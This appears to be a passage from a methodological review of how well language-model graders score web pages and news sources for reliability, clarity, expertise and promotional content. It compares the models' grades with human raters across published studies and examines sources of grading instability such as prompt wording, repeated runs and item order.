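| Affiliate link | A shop link that earns the publisher a commission | Extraction may remove the link's address, and fair reviews use such links too |
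| Advertisement label | "Sponsored" | A label is honest, and its absence proves nothing |
| One-sided claim | Benefits without side effects, prices or rivals | Spotting an omission takes knowledge of the subject |
| Undisclosed sponsorship | A brand secretly pays for a review | The page may contain no trace of the payment |
| Publisher's stake | A supplement shop writes about magnesium | A publisher with an interest can still be accurate |

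Advertising labels are the easiest sign of marketing content to detect, but counting them is among the worst ways to score it. NewsGuard gives sites credit for labelling their advertisements, whereas a grader that deducts a point for every label penalises them for it. Such a grader would also rate a page that hides its sponsor as less promotional than one that discloses it.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* that some publishers make their disclosures hard to notice with fine print or pale lettering. Extracted text doesn't preserve font size or colour, so a model might notice a disclosure that most readers miss, provided that the extraction program kept it.

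### How well can software detect hidden promotion?

Heineking and colleagues tested detectors on advertisements inside chatbot answers. They started with 6,220 answers, 1,904 of which contained an advertisement that a language model had inserted. They then had models rewrite the advertisements in different styles, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might. An overt advertisement openly praises the product, while a covert one mentions it in passing. An emotional appeal evokes feelings, while a rational one lists features such as price or battery life.

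The table gives the share of advertisements that three of the detectors found. The rewritten ones come from newer models than the originals.

| Detector | Original advertisements | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using only which words occur | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, a small model that reads pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

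MiniLM missed 119 of the original advertisements and about 710 of the covert, rational ones. The covert, rational style is hard to detect because a true statement about battery life, for example, looks like ordinary information. ModernBERT missed only about 20, and 99.5% of the answers it flagged contained an advertisement.

These results don't give an error rate for a grader that works from a prompt, because the researchers trained all three detectors on thousands of labelled examples. The advertisements were also short insertions into otherwise neutral answers, whereas a shop's article may promote its product throughout, leaving a detector no neutral text for comparison. ModernBERT's success still suggests that it would help a prompted grader to quote the promotional passages before giving a score.

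A model can correctly identify an advertisement but misstate the rule it breaks, so the model's reasons need checking. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) lists mistakes that models made when explaining why an influencer's post was advertising. Some explanations cited no law, and others cited several articles without making clear which one applied. One used an article of the Dutch Advertising Code about the general interest and morality to support a complaint about missing disclosure.

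### One score for layout and advertising

SourceBench scores unobstructed layout and the amount of advertising as one criterion. A page gets a 5 only if it has no intrusive advertisements and is easy to skim. Because the model works from extracted text, Jin and colleagues tell it to look for advertisement labels, broken-up text and repeated shop links such as "Check Price on Amazon". Frequent shop links suggest a 2 or a 3.

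One example in the prompt, a laptop review from the technology magazine PCMag, gets a 2. The stated reasons are frequent "ADVERTISEMENT" markers, stray text from auto-playing videos and more than 20 commercial prompts such as "GET IT NOW". In the prompt for content quality, a similar laptop review gets a 5 for accuracy because it relies on laboratory tests. Both scores can be right, since advertisements around a review don't change the measured battery life. But someone who saw only the 2 could not tell whether the review was confusing, cluttered or written to sell a particular laptop.

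A page from the health site Healthgrades also gets a 2, partly for repeated menu items such as "Find a Doctor" and "Sign In". On the live page, these might be buttons in a corner that few readers would notice, but extraction puts them in the middle of the text, where they look like clutter. The documentation for Apache Mahout has menu text too, but in the prompt, that text counts as standard and the page gets a 5.

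The criterion also has no anchor that fits an ad-free page with a single unbroken block of text, which is hard to skim but has nothing to dismiss. Jin and colleagues found that pages for shopping questions had the highest accuracy scores and the lowest layout scores. They attribute this to shops and review sites placing detailed, current specifications among a lot of advertising. A researcher who used layout to measure clarity might wrongly conclude that these pages explain things badly.

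No score in SourceBench, including objectivity, measures how promotional a page is. In the examples, a page recommending trench coats gets a 4 for tone despite being "slightly promotional", one point more than the official Mahout documentation. The laptop review also gets a 4 for tone because of its affiliate links, so such links can lower both the objectivity and layout scores.

### Advertising around the text and promotion within it

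A good way to tell advertising around an article from promotion within it is to check whether removing the material, such as a banner or a sales pitch, would mean rewriting the article's claims or conclusions. If it would, the promotion is within the text. Affiliate links are a borderline case because an editor can delete them without changing the words, but the commission gives the publisher a reason to recommend the product.

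In one invented example, a boiler manufacturer publishes an accurate installation manual with diagrams, pressures and wiring instructions. In another, a mattress company publishes a guide to back pain with short, friendly paragraphs and no banners or pop-ups. The guide overstates how often old mattresses cause back pain and recommends that readers replace theirs, ideally with the company's own model.

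| Page | SourceBench layout | Advertising around the text | Promotion within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler manual | 5 | None | Little |
| Mattress guide | 5 | None | Heavy |
| PCMag laptop review | 2 | Heavy | Possibly little |

The mattress guide gets the same layout score as the manual and a much higher one than the review, although the guide is the page most likely to mislead. The source-type table in *Verified Misguidance* also would not show which of the two companies is promoting more, since both publish company pages.

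Both companies have a stake in their subject, so the grader has to assess whether a particular statement serves the company's interests. The boiler company gains nothing by giving the wrong gas pressure and would get complaints if it did. But its instruction to use only its own spare parts could protect the user, the company's income or both. A grader can flag that instruction without treating the whole manual as an advertisement.

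Pop-ups and banners should count against a page's clarity score if they get in the reader's way. When a researcher wants to know whether to trust a page's claims, it is better to base the marketing score on promotion within the text. A study of how commercial the web is might count both kinds of advertising as marketing, but it should still record them separately.

### How people judged search-optimised health pages

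Website owners use search engine optimisation to make pages rank higher in search results, often for commercial reasons. Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022), in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, asked whether people notice a difference in quality. They used software to find optimised and non-optimised pages among Google results for 15 health searches, such as acne and epilepsy. Fifty lay people rated 200 of the pages on scales from 0 to 100, and 11 medical librarians rated 110 of the same pages. The average ratings included:

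| Criterion | Lay people, optimised | Lay people, non-optimised | Librarians, optimised | Librarians, non-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 69.7 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 77.0 |
| Trustworthiness | 70.9 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 78.8 |
| Objectivity | 64.7 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 66.8 |
| Understandability | 77.4 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 75.4 |

Only the difference in expertise was statistically significant (p = 0.044), and this is weak evidence. The researchers tested each criterion separately, and seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time even if optimisation made no difference. The lay people and the librarians did not differ significantly on expertise.

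Optimisation is also an imperfect stand-in for marketing. The software counted every news page as optimised, and news made up 29% of the optimised group. Commercial pages, such as those from drug companies, made up 36% of that group, compared with 15% of the non-optimised group. Many of the non-optimised pages came from clinics and doctors' offices, so the type of publisher may explain the difference in expertise better than optimisation does.

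The lay people's comments are more useful for separating clarity from marketing. Their most common complaint about the objectivity of optimised pages was advertising (16 mentions), but when discussing understandability they praised the pages' clear structure 12 times and criticised it only twice. They could find a page well organised and still object to its advertisements. They also saw screenshots of the full pages, so they could judge layout in a way that a text-only grader can't.

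### Does clear writing raise scores for reliability?

If it does, the mattress guide's friendly paragraphs could raise both its clarity score and its reliability score. Earlier research reviewed by Schultheiß and colleagues found that a clear layout increases people's trust in health sites and that advertisements reduce it. The wording of a text may matter less.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), 606 people read short texts, some from Wikipedia and some from GPT-3.5, on four topics, including the Academy Awards and malware. They rated the AI-written texts as clearer and more engaging, but not as more competent or trustworthy. The researchers had found no major errors in the AI-written texts, so equal trust was reasonable. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would have noticed a serious mistake in the clearer text.

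It also tested people, and a model might behave differently. To test a model, an editor could rewrite the magnesium post in long, clumsy sentences while keeping every claim, number and link. A grader that separates the criteria should lower only the clarity score. The editor could then restore the original prose and make one trial result false, which should lower only the reliability score. The clumsy version has to stay specific, because changing "fell asleep 17 minutes sooner" to "slept better" changes the claim, and the reliability score may fairly change with it.

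## How closely do the grades match those of human raters?

Human raters often disagree about the same source, so no grader can match all of them. The level of agreement among raters helps show how much agreement to expect from a model.

### How far people agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares the six sets of expert ratings behind Yang and Menczer's reference list, which together cover 11,520 news domains. One of the six comes from a group of professional fact-checkers. Pearson correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and Spearman correlations from 0.32 to 0.90. Most of the experts therefore ranked the sites similarly, although they used different criteria.

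The weakest correlations may come from the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites. Lin and colleagues gave each site on the list a 0 and every other site a 1. The site whatdoesitmean.com isn't on the list, so it got a 1, although the fact-checkers gave it 0 and MBFC's rating converts to 0.11.

Experts who agree on the order of sites can still give them very different scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, four outlets scored as follows:

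| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The Chicago Tribune falls below NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 in the fact-checkers' scores but not in the other three sets. Of the sites the fact-checkers rated, 80% fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes Media's. Much of this gap is probably because the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, most of them poor, but the Chicago Tribune's scores suggest that the fact-checkers were also stricter.

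In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) watched 23 members of a German state parliament and 20 US journalists rate live news sites. They chose the politicians to represent readers of varied political views. Each person rated three sites from their own country on a five-point scale from "very unreliable" to "very reliable", spending about five minutes on each. Outside fact-checkers or rating organisations had already judged all six sites unreliable.

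Depending on the site, 52% to 78% of the politicians chose one of the two lowest scores, compared with 70% to 85% of the journalists. The politicians more often chose "partially reliable, partially unreliable". Journalists may be better at spotting a bad site, but the two groups rated different sites, and Heuer and Glassman deliberately included a less extreme site in the German set.

Even when most people think a site is poor, they may not give it the same score. For one German site, four politicians chose the lowest score, eight the second lowest, ten the middle one and one "reliable". Two of these politicians picked at random would have given the same score only 31% of the time. For journalists rating the US site with the most "very unreliable" ratings, the figure is 41%.

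Two raters in *Beyond Belief* (2026) agreed slightly more when they judged how trustworthy 180 texts seemed. They gave the same score 46% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.39, so a model that copied the first rater perfectly would still differ from the second on 54% of the texts. One rater's average score was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75, and they disagreed mostly about texts in the middle and upper part of the scale.

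People agree much better when they share detailed questions. DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written health information, has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. For *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026), three of its authors used DISCERN to rate 75 websites about type 2 diabetes. The correlations between their total scores were 0.88 to 0.92.

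Raters for *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists' websites* also used DISCERN. After calibrating their scoring, two of them reached an intraclass correlation of 0.87 on 113 sites, which means that about 87% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the sites rather than from differences between the raters or chance.

### SourceBench's test on 45 pages

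Jin and colleagues tested their grader on the 45 pages that the two graduate students had scored by hand. The grader was Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba. Its mean absolute errors, measured against the average of the students' scores, were:

| Criterion | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.37 |
| Domain authority | 0.41 |
| Author accountability | 0.44 |
| Layout and advertising | 0.46 |
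| Objectivity | 0.50 |
| Ownership transparency | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.56 |
| Freshness | 0.91 |
| Average of all criteria | 0.20 |

Jin and colleagues write that the errors are within half a point on every criterion, but those for ownership, relevance and freshness are larger.

The paper doesn't report how closely the two students agreed with each other, which makes the model's errors hard to interpret. If one student gives a page a 4 and the other a 5, their average is 4.5, and any whole number from the model is off by at least half a point. Some of the error could therefore come from disagreement between the students.

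The final figure of 0.20 appears to be the error in each page's average score, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average of the eight criterion errors is higher, at 0.52. For example, the model might score the magnesium post one point too high for author and layout, one point too low for freshness and objectivity, and correctly on the other four criteria. Its mean error per criterion would be 0.5, but the post's average score would be correct.

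If the errors on k criteria are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging divides the typical error by about √k, which here gives 0.52 / √8 = 0.18, close to the reported 0.20. This is good evidence that the model had no strong overall tendency to be generous or harsh on these pages. Errors cancelling across 16 questions may also help explain why people's DISCERN totals agree so well. But averaging doesn't help someone who wants to remove outdated pages, because they would use the freshness score alone, which has an error of 0.91.

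The reported errors may also be too low, because Jin and colleagues used the same 45 pages to choose the few-shot examples. The model could copy the scores attached to these examples, though copying alone would have little effect. If the model made no error on the four freshness examples, its error on the other 41 pages would be 1.00, compared with 0.91 across all 45.

Selecting the examples could have a larger effect. Someone who tries many sets of examples and keeps the one with the lowest error will probably choose a set that happens to suit those 45 pages, so the error on new pages would be higher. Jin and colleagues could have avoided this by using some pages to choose the examples and others to measure the error.

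A grader can also have a small error and still be useless. Suppose the students gave 10 pages a 5, 25 pages a 4 and 10 pages a 3. A program that always answered 4 would have an error of 20/45, or 0.44, which is lower than Qwen-Plus's error on five of the eight criteria. But it would give the best and worst pages the same score. The students' real scores may have varied more than this, but Jin and colleagues report neither the spread of those scores nor a rank correlation.

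The high system averages in *SourceBench* suggest that many pages scored near 4. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) also reports clusters of high scores, though outside web grading. The model's scores were mostly within one point of the average of 16 experts. But where both the model and the experts gave nearly everything top marks, the scores varied too little to compare rankings usefully.

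### Six criteria for Italian news

In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) asked narrower questions. They took five criteria from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates news sites, and added one about the type of article. GPT-4o and three human annotators gave a total of 6,081 answers to questions about 352 articles from 34 Italian publishers.

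Two of the annotators were media and communication specialists, and the third was a doctoral student in data science. Two people read each article. The researchers removed the names of publishers and authors so that these would not bias the annotators. The results were:

| Criterion | Possible answers | Kappa, GPT-4o and people | Articles on which the annotators differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative targeting of a person or group | 2 | 0.71 | 30 of 340 |
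| Type of article | 5 | Above 0.40 | Not reported |
| Opening summary of the main facts | 2 | 0.40 | Not reported |
| Headline accuracy | 4 | Below 0.40 | 108 of 340 |
| Bias | 4 | 0.21 | 79 of 340 |
| Sensational language | 4 | 0.17 | 72 of 340 |

Pratelli and colleagues describe the agreement on the first three criteria as good, but a kappa of 0.71 is moderate and one of 0.40 is weak on the scale they cite.

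The kappas cover only articles on which the two annotators agreed. This gives a clear answer to compare with GPT-4o's, but it excludes the hardest cases, which for headline accuracy were almost a third of the articles. The annotators could also consult each other when in doubt, so they would probably have disagreed more often working separately.

The low kappa for sensational language understates how closely GPT-4o matched the annotators. The annotators agreed that 188 articles were neutral. GPT-4o rated 82 of these "neutral", 96 "quite neutral" and 10 "quite sensational". Ordinary kappa counts all 106 differences as complete disagreements, although most are only one step apart on the scale.

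Pratelli and colleagues then reduced the four answers to two, sensational or neutral. With two answers, GPT-4o matched the annotators on 178 of the 188 articles. Kappa for the whole criterion rose from 0.17 to 0.55, and the same change raised kappa for bias from 0.21 to 0.48. The simpler scale no longer separates a neutral article from one with a slightly excited tone. A weighted kappa on the four original answers would have kept this distinction and still shown that most errors were small.

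The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o could settle large disagreements between annotators, judging its answers against a later human review. GPT-4o matched the review on all 4 articles for bias, 9 of 11 for headline accuracy, 7 of 11 for sensational language and 18 of 30 for negative targeting. The reviewers could not settle the other 12 negative targeting cases. These results are promising, but the samples are small. If the reviewers knew GPT-4o's answers, that may have influenced their decisions.

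### Eight models and a panel of editors

Averaging scores from many people gives a more stable reference than relying on two people. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) used ratings of 30 news articles from 27 editors at European public broadcasters. The criteria were in-depth analysis, relevance across borders, diversity (stories about under-reported communities) and a forward-looking approach. None of these criteria covers reliability, but in-depth analysis overlaps with expertise because the editors' guide asked for analysis by specialists.

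The editors' intraclass correlations were 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for the forward-looking criterion. These figures apply to the panel's average score, which is much more stable than one editor's. If the average of k editors has an intraclass correlation of R, the value for a single editor is R / (k − (k − 1)R). With 15 editors, for example, 0.94 for the panel would mean about 0.51 for one editor, and 0.75 would mean about 0.17.

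Editors using the same guide can also give very different scores. One editor's average for diversity was 0.18 and another's was 3.2, though not every editor rated every article. A model that matched the panel well could still disagree with most of its members.

Eight models scored the same articles in English translation, giving their reasons before each score. Mel and Noir averaged the scores and compared each model's top five articles with the editors' top five:

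| Models | Articles shared with the editors' top five |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral NeMo | 4 |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B | 3 |
| Command R+, WizardLM-2, Mistral Large | 2 |

(The paper gives the overlap for the best two models as 75%, which is impossible with lists of five. Its own lists show four matches, or 80%.)

Picking five of the 30 articles at random would match at least two of the editors' choices about 18% of the time, but four or more only about once in 1,100 attempts. The results for the best two models are therefore very unlikely to be luck, while those for the bottom three are weak evidence of any agreement.

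Command R+ and Mistral Large each matched two articles in the top five, but Command R+ put the editors' two favourites first, while Mistral Large put three other articles ahead of its two matches. Command R+ scored 0.82 and Mistral Large 0.51 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing the editors' highest-rated articles near the top.

Mistral NeMo, a small model, also did better than Mistral Large. The test used only 30 articles, so this result may not hold on a new sample, but it is a reason to try a cheaper model before paying for a bigger one. The comparison covers only the top of a combined ranking, so it can't show whether a model would correctly identify the worst articles or score each criterion well.

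### The same questionnaire, very different results

Srinivasan and colleagues also had ChatGPT give each diabetes website a DISCERN total. The three human raters agreed with one another, but ChatGPT's correlations with them were only 0.17 to 0.22, and none was statistically significant. ChatGPT also scored the sites higher, with an average of 58.5 compared with 42.6 for the human raters, which moves the average site from "fair" to "good" on the study's scale.

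The prompt was a likely cause. It gave ChatGPT the website's address and asked for a total DISCERN score out of 80. It didn't include the 16 questions, explain what each score means, or ask for the individual scores. ChatGPT had to recall the questionnaire and apply it without showing its work.

Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz (2026), in *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus*, used a more detailed prompt, which contained the criteria and scoring rules but not the exact wording of the questions. They tested ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, on transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about cancer immunotherapy, with the names of speakers and institutions hidden. Three oncologists scored the same transcripts.

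The oncologists' average DISCERN total was 51.6. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude both averaged 50.7, but Gemini averaged 64.6 and MedGemma 62.5. Similar averages could hide many errors on individual transcripts, so the researchers also checked which transcripts each model would rate as adequate. A transcript was adequate if it passed at least three of four tests: DISCERN, overall quality, how understandable the information was, and how actionable it was.

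The oncologists found 35 video transcripts adequate and 55 inadequate. ChatGPT-5.5 accepted 33 of the adequate ones and 6 of the inadequate ones, for a kappa of 0.82 with the oncologists' ratings. MedGemma accepted 26 of the inadequate transcripts, and Gemini accepted 43 (78%).

The two DISCERN studies differ in their models, prompts and material, so the better results in the second can't be credited to the prompt alone. The four models in the immunotherapy study received the same instructions and transcripts but differed in how well they agreed with human raters, so good agreement for one model doesn't guarantee it for another, even when both are recent. The medical model's poor result also suggests that subject knowledge alone doesn't make a model score like a specialist.

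A consistently generous model may still be useful if it ranks sources correctly, because a researcher can raise the pass mark. A high correlation with human scores would show that it does. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached human-like agreement, as measured by kappa. A report on a new grader should therefore include measures of both correlation and agreement.

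### Are observable features easier to grade?

A grader can check whether a page has a particular feature instead of rating how good the page is. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, had ChatGPT label whether web pages had each of 15 features. Three members of the research team independently labelled 50 of the pages, making 2,250 decisions. On average, a person and ChatGPT gave the same answer 88% of the time.

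The table shows eight of the features. Agreement among the three people is reported as AC1, a statistic related to kappa that works better when almost every page gets the same answer.

| Feature | AC1 among people | Same answer from a person and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural repetition of keywords | 1.00 | 100% |
| Unsupported claim to be the only genuine source | 1.00 | 100% |
| Statistics near the top | 0.87 | 92% |
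| Sections that explain ideas in plain language | 0.80 | 90% |
| Clear signs of who published the page | 0.71 | 83% |
| Citations in the text | 0.68 | 80% |
| Authoritative tone | 0.68 | 75% |
| Summary at the top | 0.30 | 75% |

The two perfect results may be weak evidence of ChatGPT's accuracy. Both features are signs of a bad page and are probably rare. If none of the 50 pages had them, a program that always answered "no" would also have scored 100%. A better test would include enough pages with each feature to show whether ChatGPT can find it.

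The human raters agreed less about whether a source had a summary at the top than about any other feature, even though this seems easy to check. They may have differed over whether an ordinary opening paragraph counts as a summary. Even plainly visible features can need definitions that settle borderline cases.

Guerra and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could replace a human annotator. They left out one of the three annotators at a time and compared both that person's answers and ChatGPT's with those of the other two. ChatGPT passed on all 15 features, but the test gave it an allowance of 0.15 because a model costs less than a skilled annotator. On the same test, Gemini passed on 14 features and Perplexity on 11.

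Language models also agree well with people when sorting pages into defined categories. In *Verified Misguidance*, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with the majority label from three people at a kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 on five classification tasks, such as identifying the source type. The three people agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.81, a measure similar to kappa for several raters.

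*CHASE* (2026) reports weaker results for broader qualities. Three people and a model scored 60 documents for factual accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Agreement among the people was 0.72 (alpha), and the model's Spearman correlation with them was 0.58. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappas in *Verified Misguidance*, because the measures and the material differ. But the pattern is similar to that for Italian news, where GPT-4o did much better on negative targeting than on bias.

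Models don't always match human raters more closely on observable features than on broader judgements. Freshness depends largely on a date, yet it had the largest error in *SourceBench*, where the scale has no suitable score for an old page that is still correct. Whether an article opens with a summary of the facts is a yes-or-no question, but GPT-4o's kappa on it was only 0.40. ChatGPT-5.5 closely matched the oncologists on a judgement that combined several broad qualities.

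The number of possible answers also matters. GPT-4o's agreement on bias more than doubled when Pratelli and colleagues cut the options from four to two, even though bias was no easier to observe. Clear definitions and fewer answers may therefore explain much of the advantage of feature checks. To separate these effects, researchers could have the same people and model score expertise from 1 to 5 and answer yes-or-no questions about the author's credentials on the same pages.

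### Which criteria agree best, and are the shared scores right?

Agreement tends to be highest on narrow questions about what a page is or does, such as whether it comes from a company or attacks a particular group. It is often low on tone. Sensational language and bias had the lowest kappas for Italian news, and authoritative tone was tied for last among the 15 features of web pages. But tone isn't always the worst. In *SourceBench*, the error for objectivity was close to the average for all eight criteria.

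The evidence for the four criteria in the magnesium example is uneven:

- **Expertise:** The closest tests cover whether a page identifies its author or publisher. They don't test whether a model can recognise real knowledge of the subject.
- **Reliability:** Factual accuracy had the smallest error in *SourceBench*, but the test had only 45 pages and two raters.
- **Clarity:** People and ChatGPT usually agreed on whether a page had sections in plain language. This covers only part of clarity, and a page can be clear without such sections.
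- **Marketing content:** The nearest test is for promotional or quirky wording with few checkable facts. A person and ChatGPT agreed on this 99% of the time, but such wording may have been rare in the sample.

Close agreement on reliability doesn't prove that the scores are right. The magnesium post cites two trials but overstates their results. If neither the human raters nor the model read the trials, they might all give the post a 5 for citing primary sources and miss the exaggeration.

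The human scores may also be a poor standard. In Loru and colleagues' experiment with Italian news sites, the participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, so a model that copied them would have done no better. Specialists' ratings are a safer standard, but Yaslikaya and colleagues point out that even the majority view of three oncologists is not an external gold standard. A model that disagrees with a human rater may be right, as GPT-4o was in several of the disagreements over headlines.

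A test of accuracy needs evidence from outside the ratings. For pages about magnesium, specialists could compare each claim with the original trials and count the errors. Researchers could then check whether the model and the human raters each gave lower reliability scores to the pages with more serious errors.

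## What can change a grade when the quality has not changed?

A grader may give the same post about magnesium a 3 for reliability one day and a 4 the next, even though nobody has edited it. The grade can change when the researcher reruns the grader, rewords a criterion or switches to another model. It can also change if the publisher adds a doctor's name or a new date without changing the claims.

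Most of the evidence about causes on the researcher's side comes from studies in which language models judged AI output rather than web pages. Both tasks involve reading a text and comparing it with a written criterion, so the same causes should affect web graders, though the effects may be larger or smaller.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Thieffry and Martinc's readability grader, for example, changed almost a quarter of its answers on a second run. A common remedy is to run the prompt several times and take the most frequent answer.

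Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting as a remedy on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no questions, each about whether an AI-written research report or the record of an AI agent's coding work meets one requirement. Human annotators determined the correct answers. Voting helped a little on the reports and more on the coding records, and most of the gain came within three to five votes.

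Adding runs to a majority vote soon stops helping because it removes only chance errors. Suppose a model judges one page correctly 80% of the time and its runs are independent. The majority of three runs is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time because it usually misreads the page, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority of five is right 32%.

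A web grader with a five-point scale could grade each page three or five times and use the median score. The spread also helps show which pages need a person's attention. A page that gets a 2, a 3 and a 5 needs it more than one that gets a 3 every time, although a consistent 3 can still be wrong.

Other things change when runs are further apart. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats its chatbot audits weeks or months later will probably get different results. New reporting appears in the meantime, and a chatbot's answers also depend on the user's location, language and subscription. A grader that searches the web has the same problem. Using a saved copy of the page and a fixed version of the model avoids most of it.

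### The wording of a criterion

Peng and colleagues also compared their standard prompt with a flexible variant, which allowed equivalent wording, and a strict one, which required the text to meet the requirement explicitly and completely. The table shows how many points each variant raised or lowered the judge's balanced accuracy by. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on requirements that the text met and on those it didn't.

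| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the table only partly supports this. Kimi K2.6 is the best of the six on coding, yet the strict prompt lowered its score by more than GPT-OSS-120B's score rose. The comparison used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding questions, so a change of two or three points could be chance. Neither variant helped every model, so a prompt that improves one grader may harm another.

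The results for reports are a better guide to web grading than the results for long coding records, because a web article is more like a report. No change in the report results was larger than four points.

When Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found two main kinds of error. Some judges passed a text that met only part of a requirement, while others added conditions of their own. If a web rubric asks for the author's qualifications, the first kind of judge might accept a page that gives only a name, and the second might reject a qualified doctor because the page doesn't say where she studied. A rubric that states the minimum needed to meet each requirement would guard against both errors.

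Overlapping criteria can also make graders disagree. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, from July 2026, studies models that judge the citations in an AI-written report. Its relevance prompt partly tells the judge to check whether the cited page supports the claim, although a separate criterion covers support. The six models that drafted the answer key disagreed on 263 decisions about relevance and 115 about support. They disagreed most often about pages that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. A rubric for web sources could cause the same confusion if its description of expertise mentioned accuracy.

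### Does the verdict depend on the text?

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) that a criterion's wording can predict a judge's verdict. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, checked AI answers to health questions and research queries against yes-or-no criteria. They trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance.

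That result may not be a fault in the judge, because some criteria are so rarely met that "no" is a good guess. In Jacques and colleagues' study of health sources, 93% of the sources didn't name an author with credentials, so someone who answered "no" for every source without opening it would usually be right.

The reversal tests by Bagaria and colleagues are stronger evidence. For each of 493 criteria, a model other than the judge wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers then kept the same answers and reversed the criteria. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

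These figures probably exaggerate the problem for current graders. A small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, and some of them may not have been true opposites. The judge was also small and old. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the judge, scored 51.6 on RuVerBench's research reports, hardly better than guessing, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1.

A researcher can run a similar check on a web grader in an afternoon. The grader's answer to "Does the page name its author?" should change when the researcher deletes the byline. It should also be the opposite of the grader's answer to "Does the page leave its author unnamed?"

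### The order and number of items in a call

There is less evidence on whether the order of criteria within a prompt affects grades. It plausibly could, because the first scores may influence the later ones. Grading 50 pages with the criteria in their usual order and again in reverse would show whether the average scores change.

More research has looked at the order of the texts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that choose the better of two AI answers. The standard precaution is to ask twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts differ. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts were contradictory in 15.2% of groups of five answers. For example, the judge might prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

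Adding up the model's probabilities for each verdict across both orders cut the rate of contradictions to 4.4%. Many of the original contradictions involved ties, however, and these can be rational. A judge may see no clear difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still rightly prefer A to C because two small differences add up. Combining the probabilities in this way would also suit anyone who compares web pages in pairs.

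Putting several criteria in one call can also reduce accuracy. In RuVerBench, the effect was small and mixed on research reports, but every judge did worse on coding records once a call contained four or five requirements, often by 10 points or more. The coding records averaged about 49,400 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 7,100 for the reports, so the judge had to find evidence for several decisions in a much longer text.

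A 1,500-word web article is about 2,000 tokens long, so scoring it on four criteria in one call probably won't reduce accuracy. Scoring ten long pages together is riskier, as *AuthorityBench* found with domains.

### Longer scales and conflicting scores

A model's scores can conflict with its own comparisons of the same answers. Wang and colleagues had models score AI answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They counted a conflict whenever the comparison didn't match the order of the scores. They found conflicts in 23.3% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% with GPT-4o.

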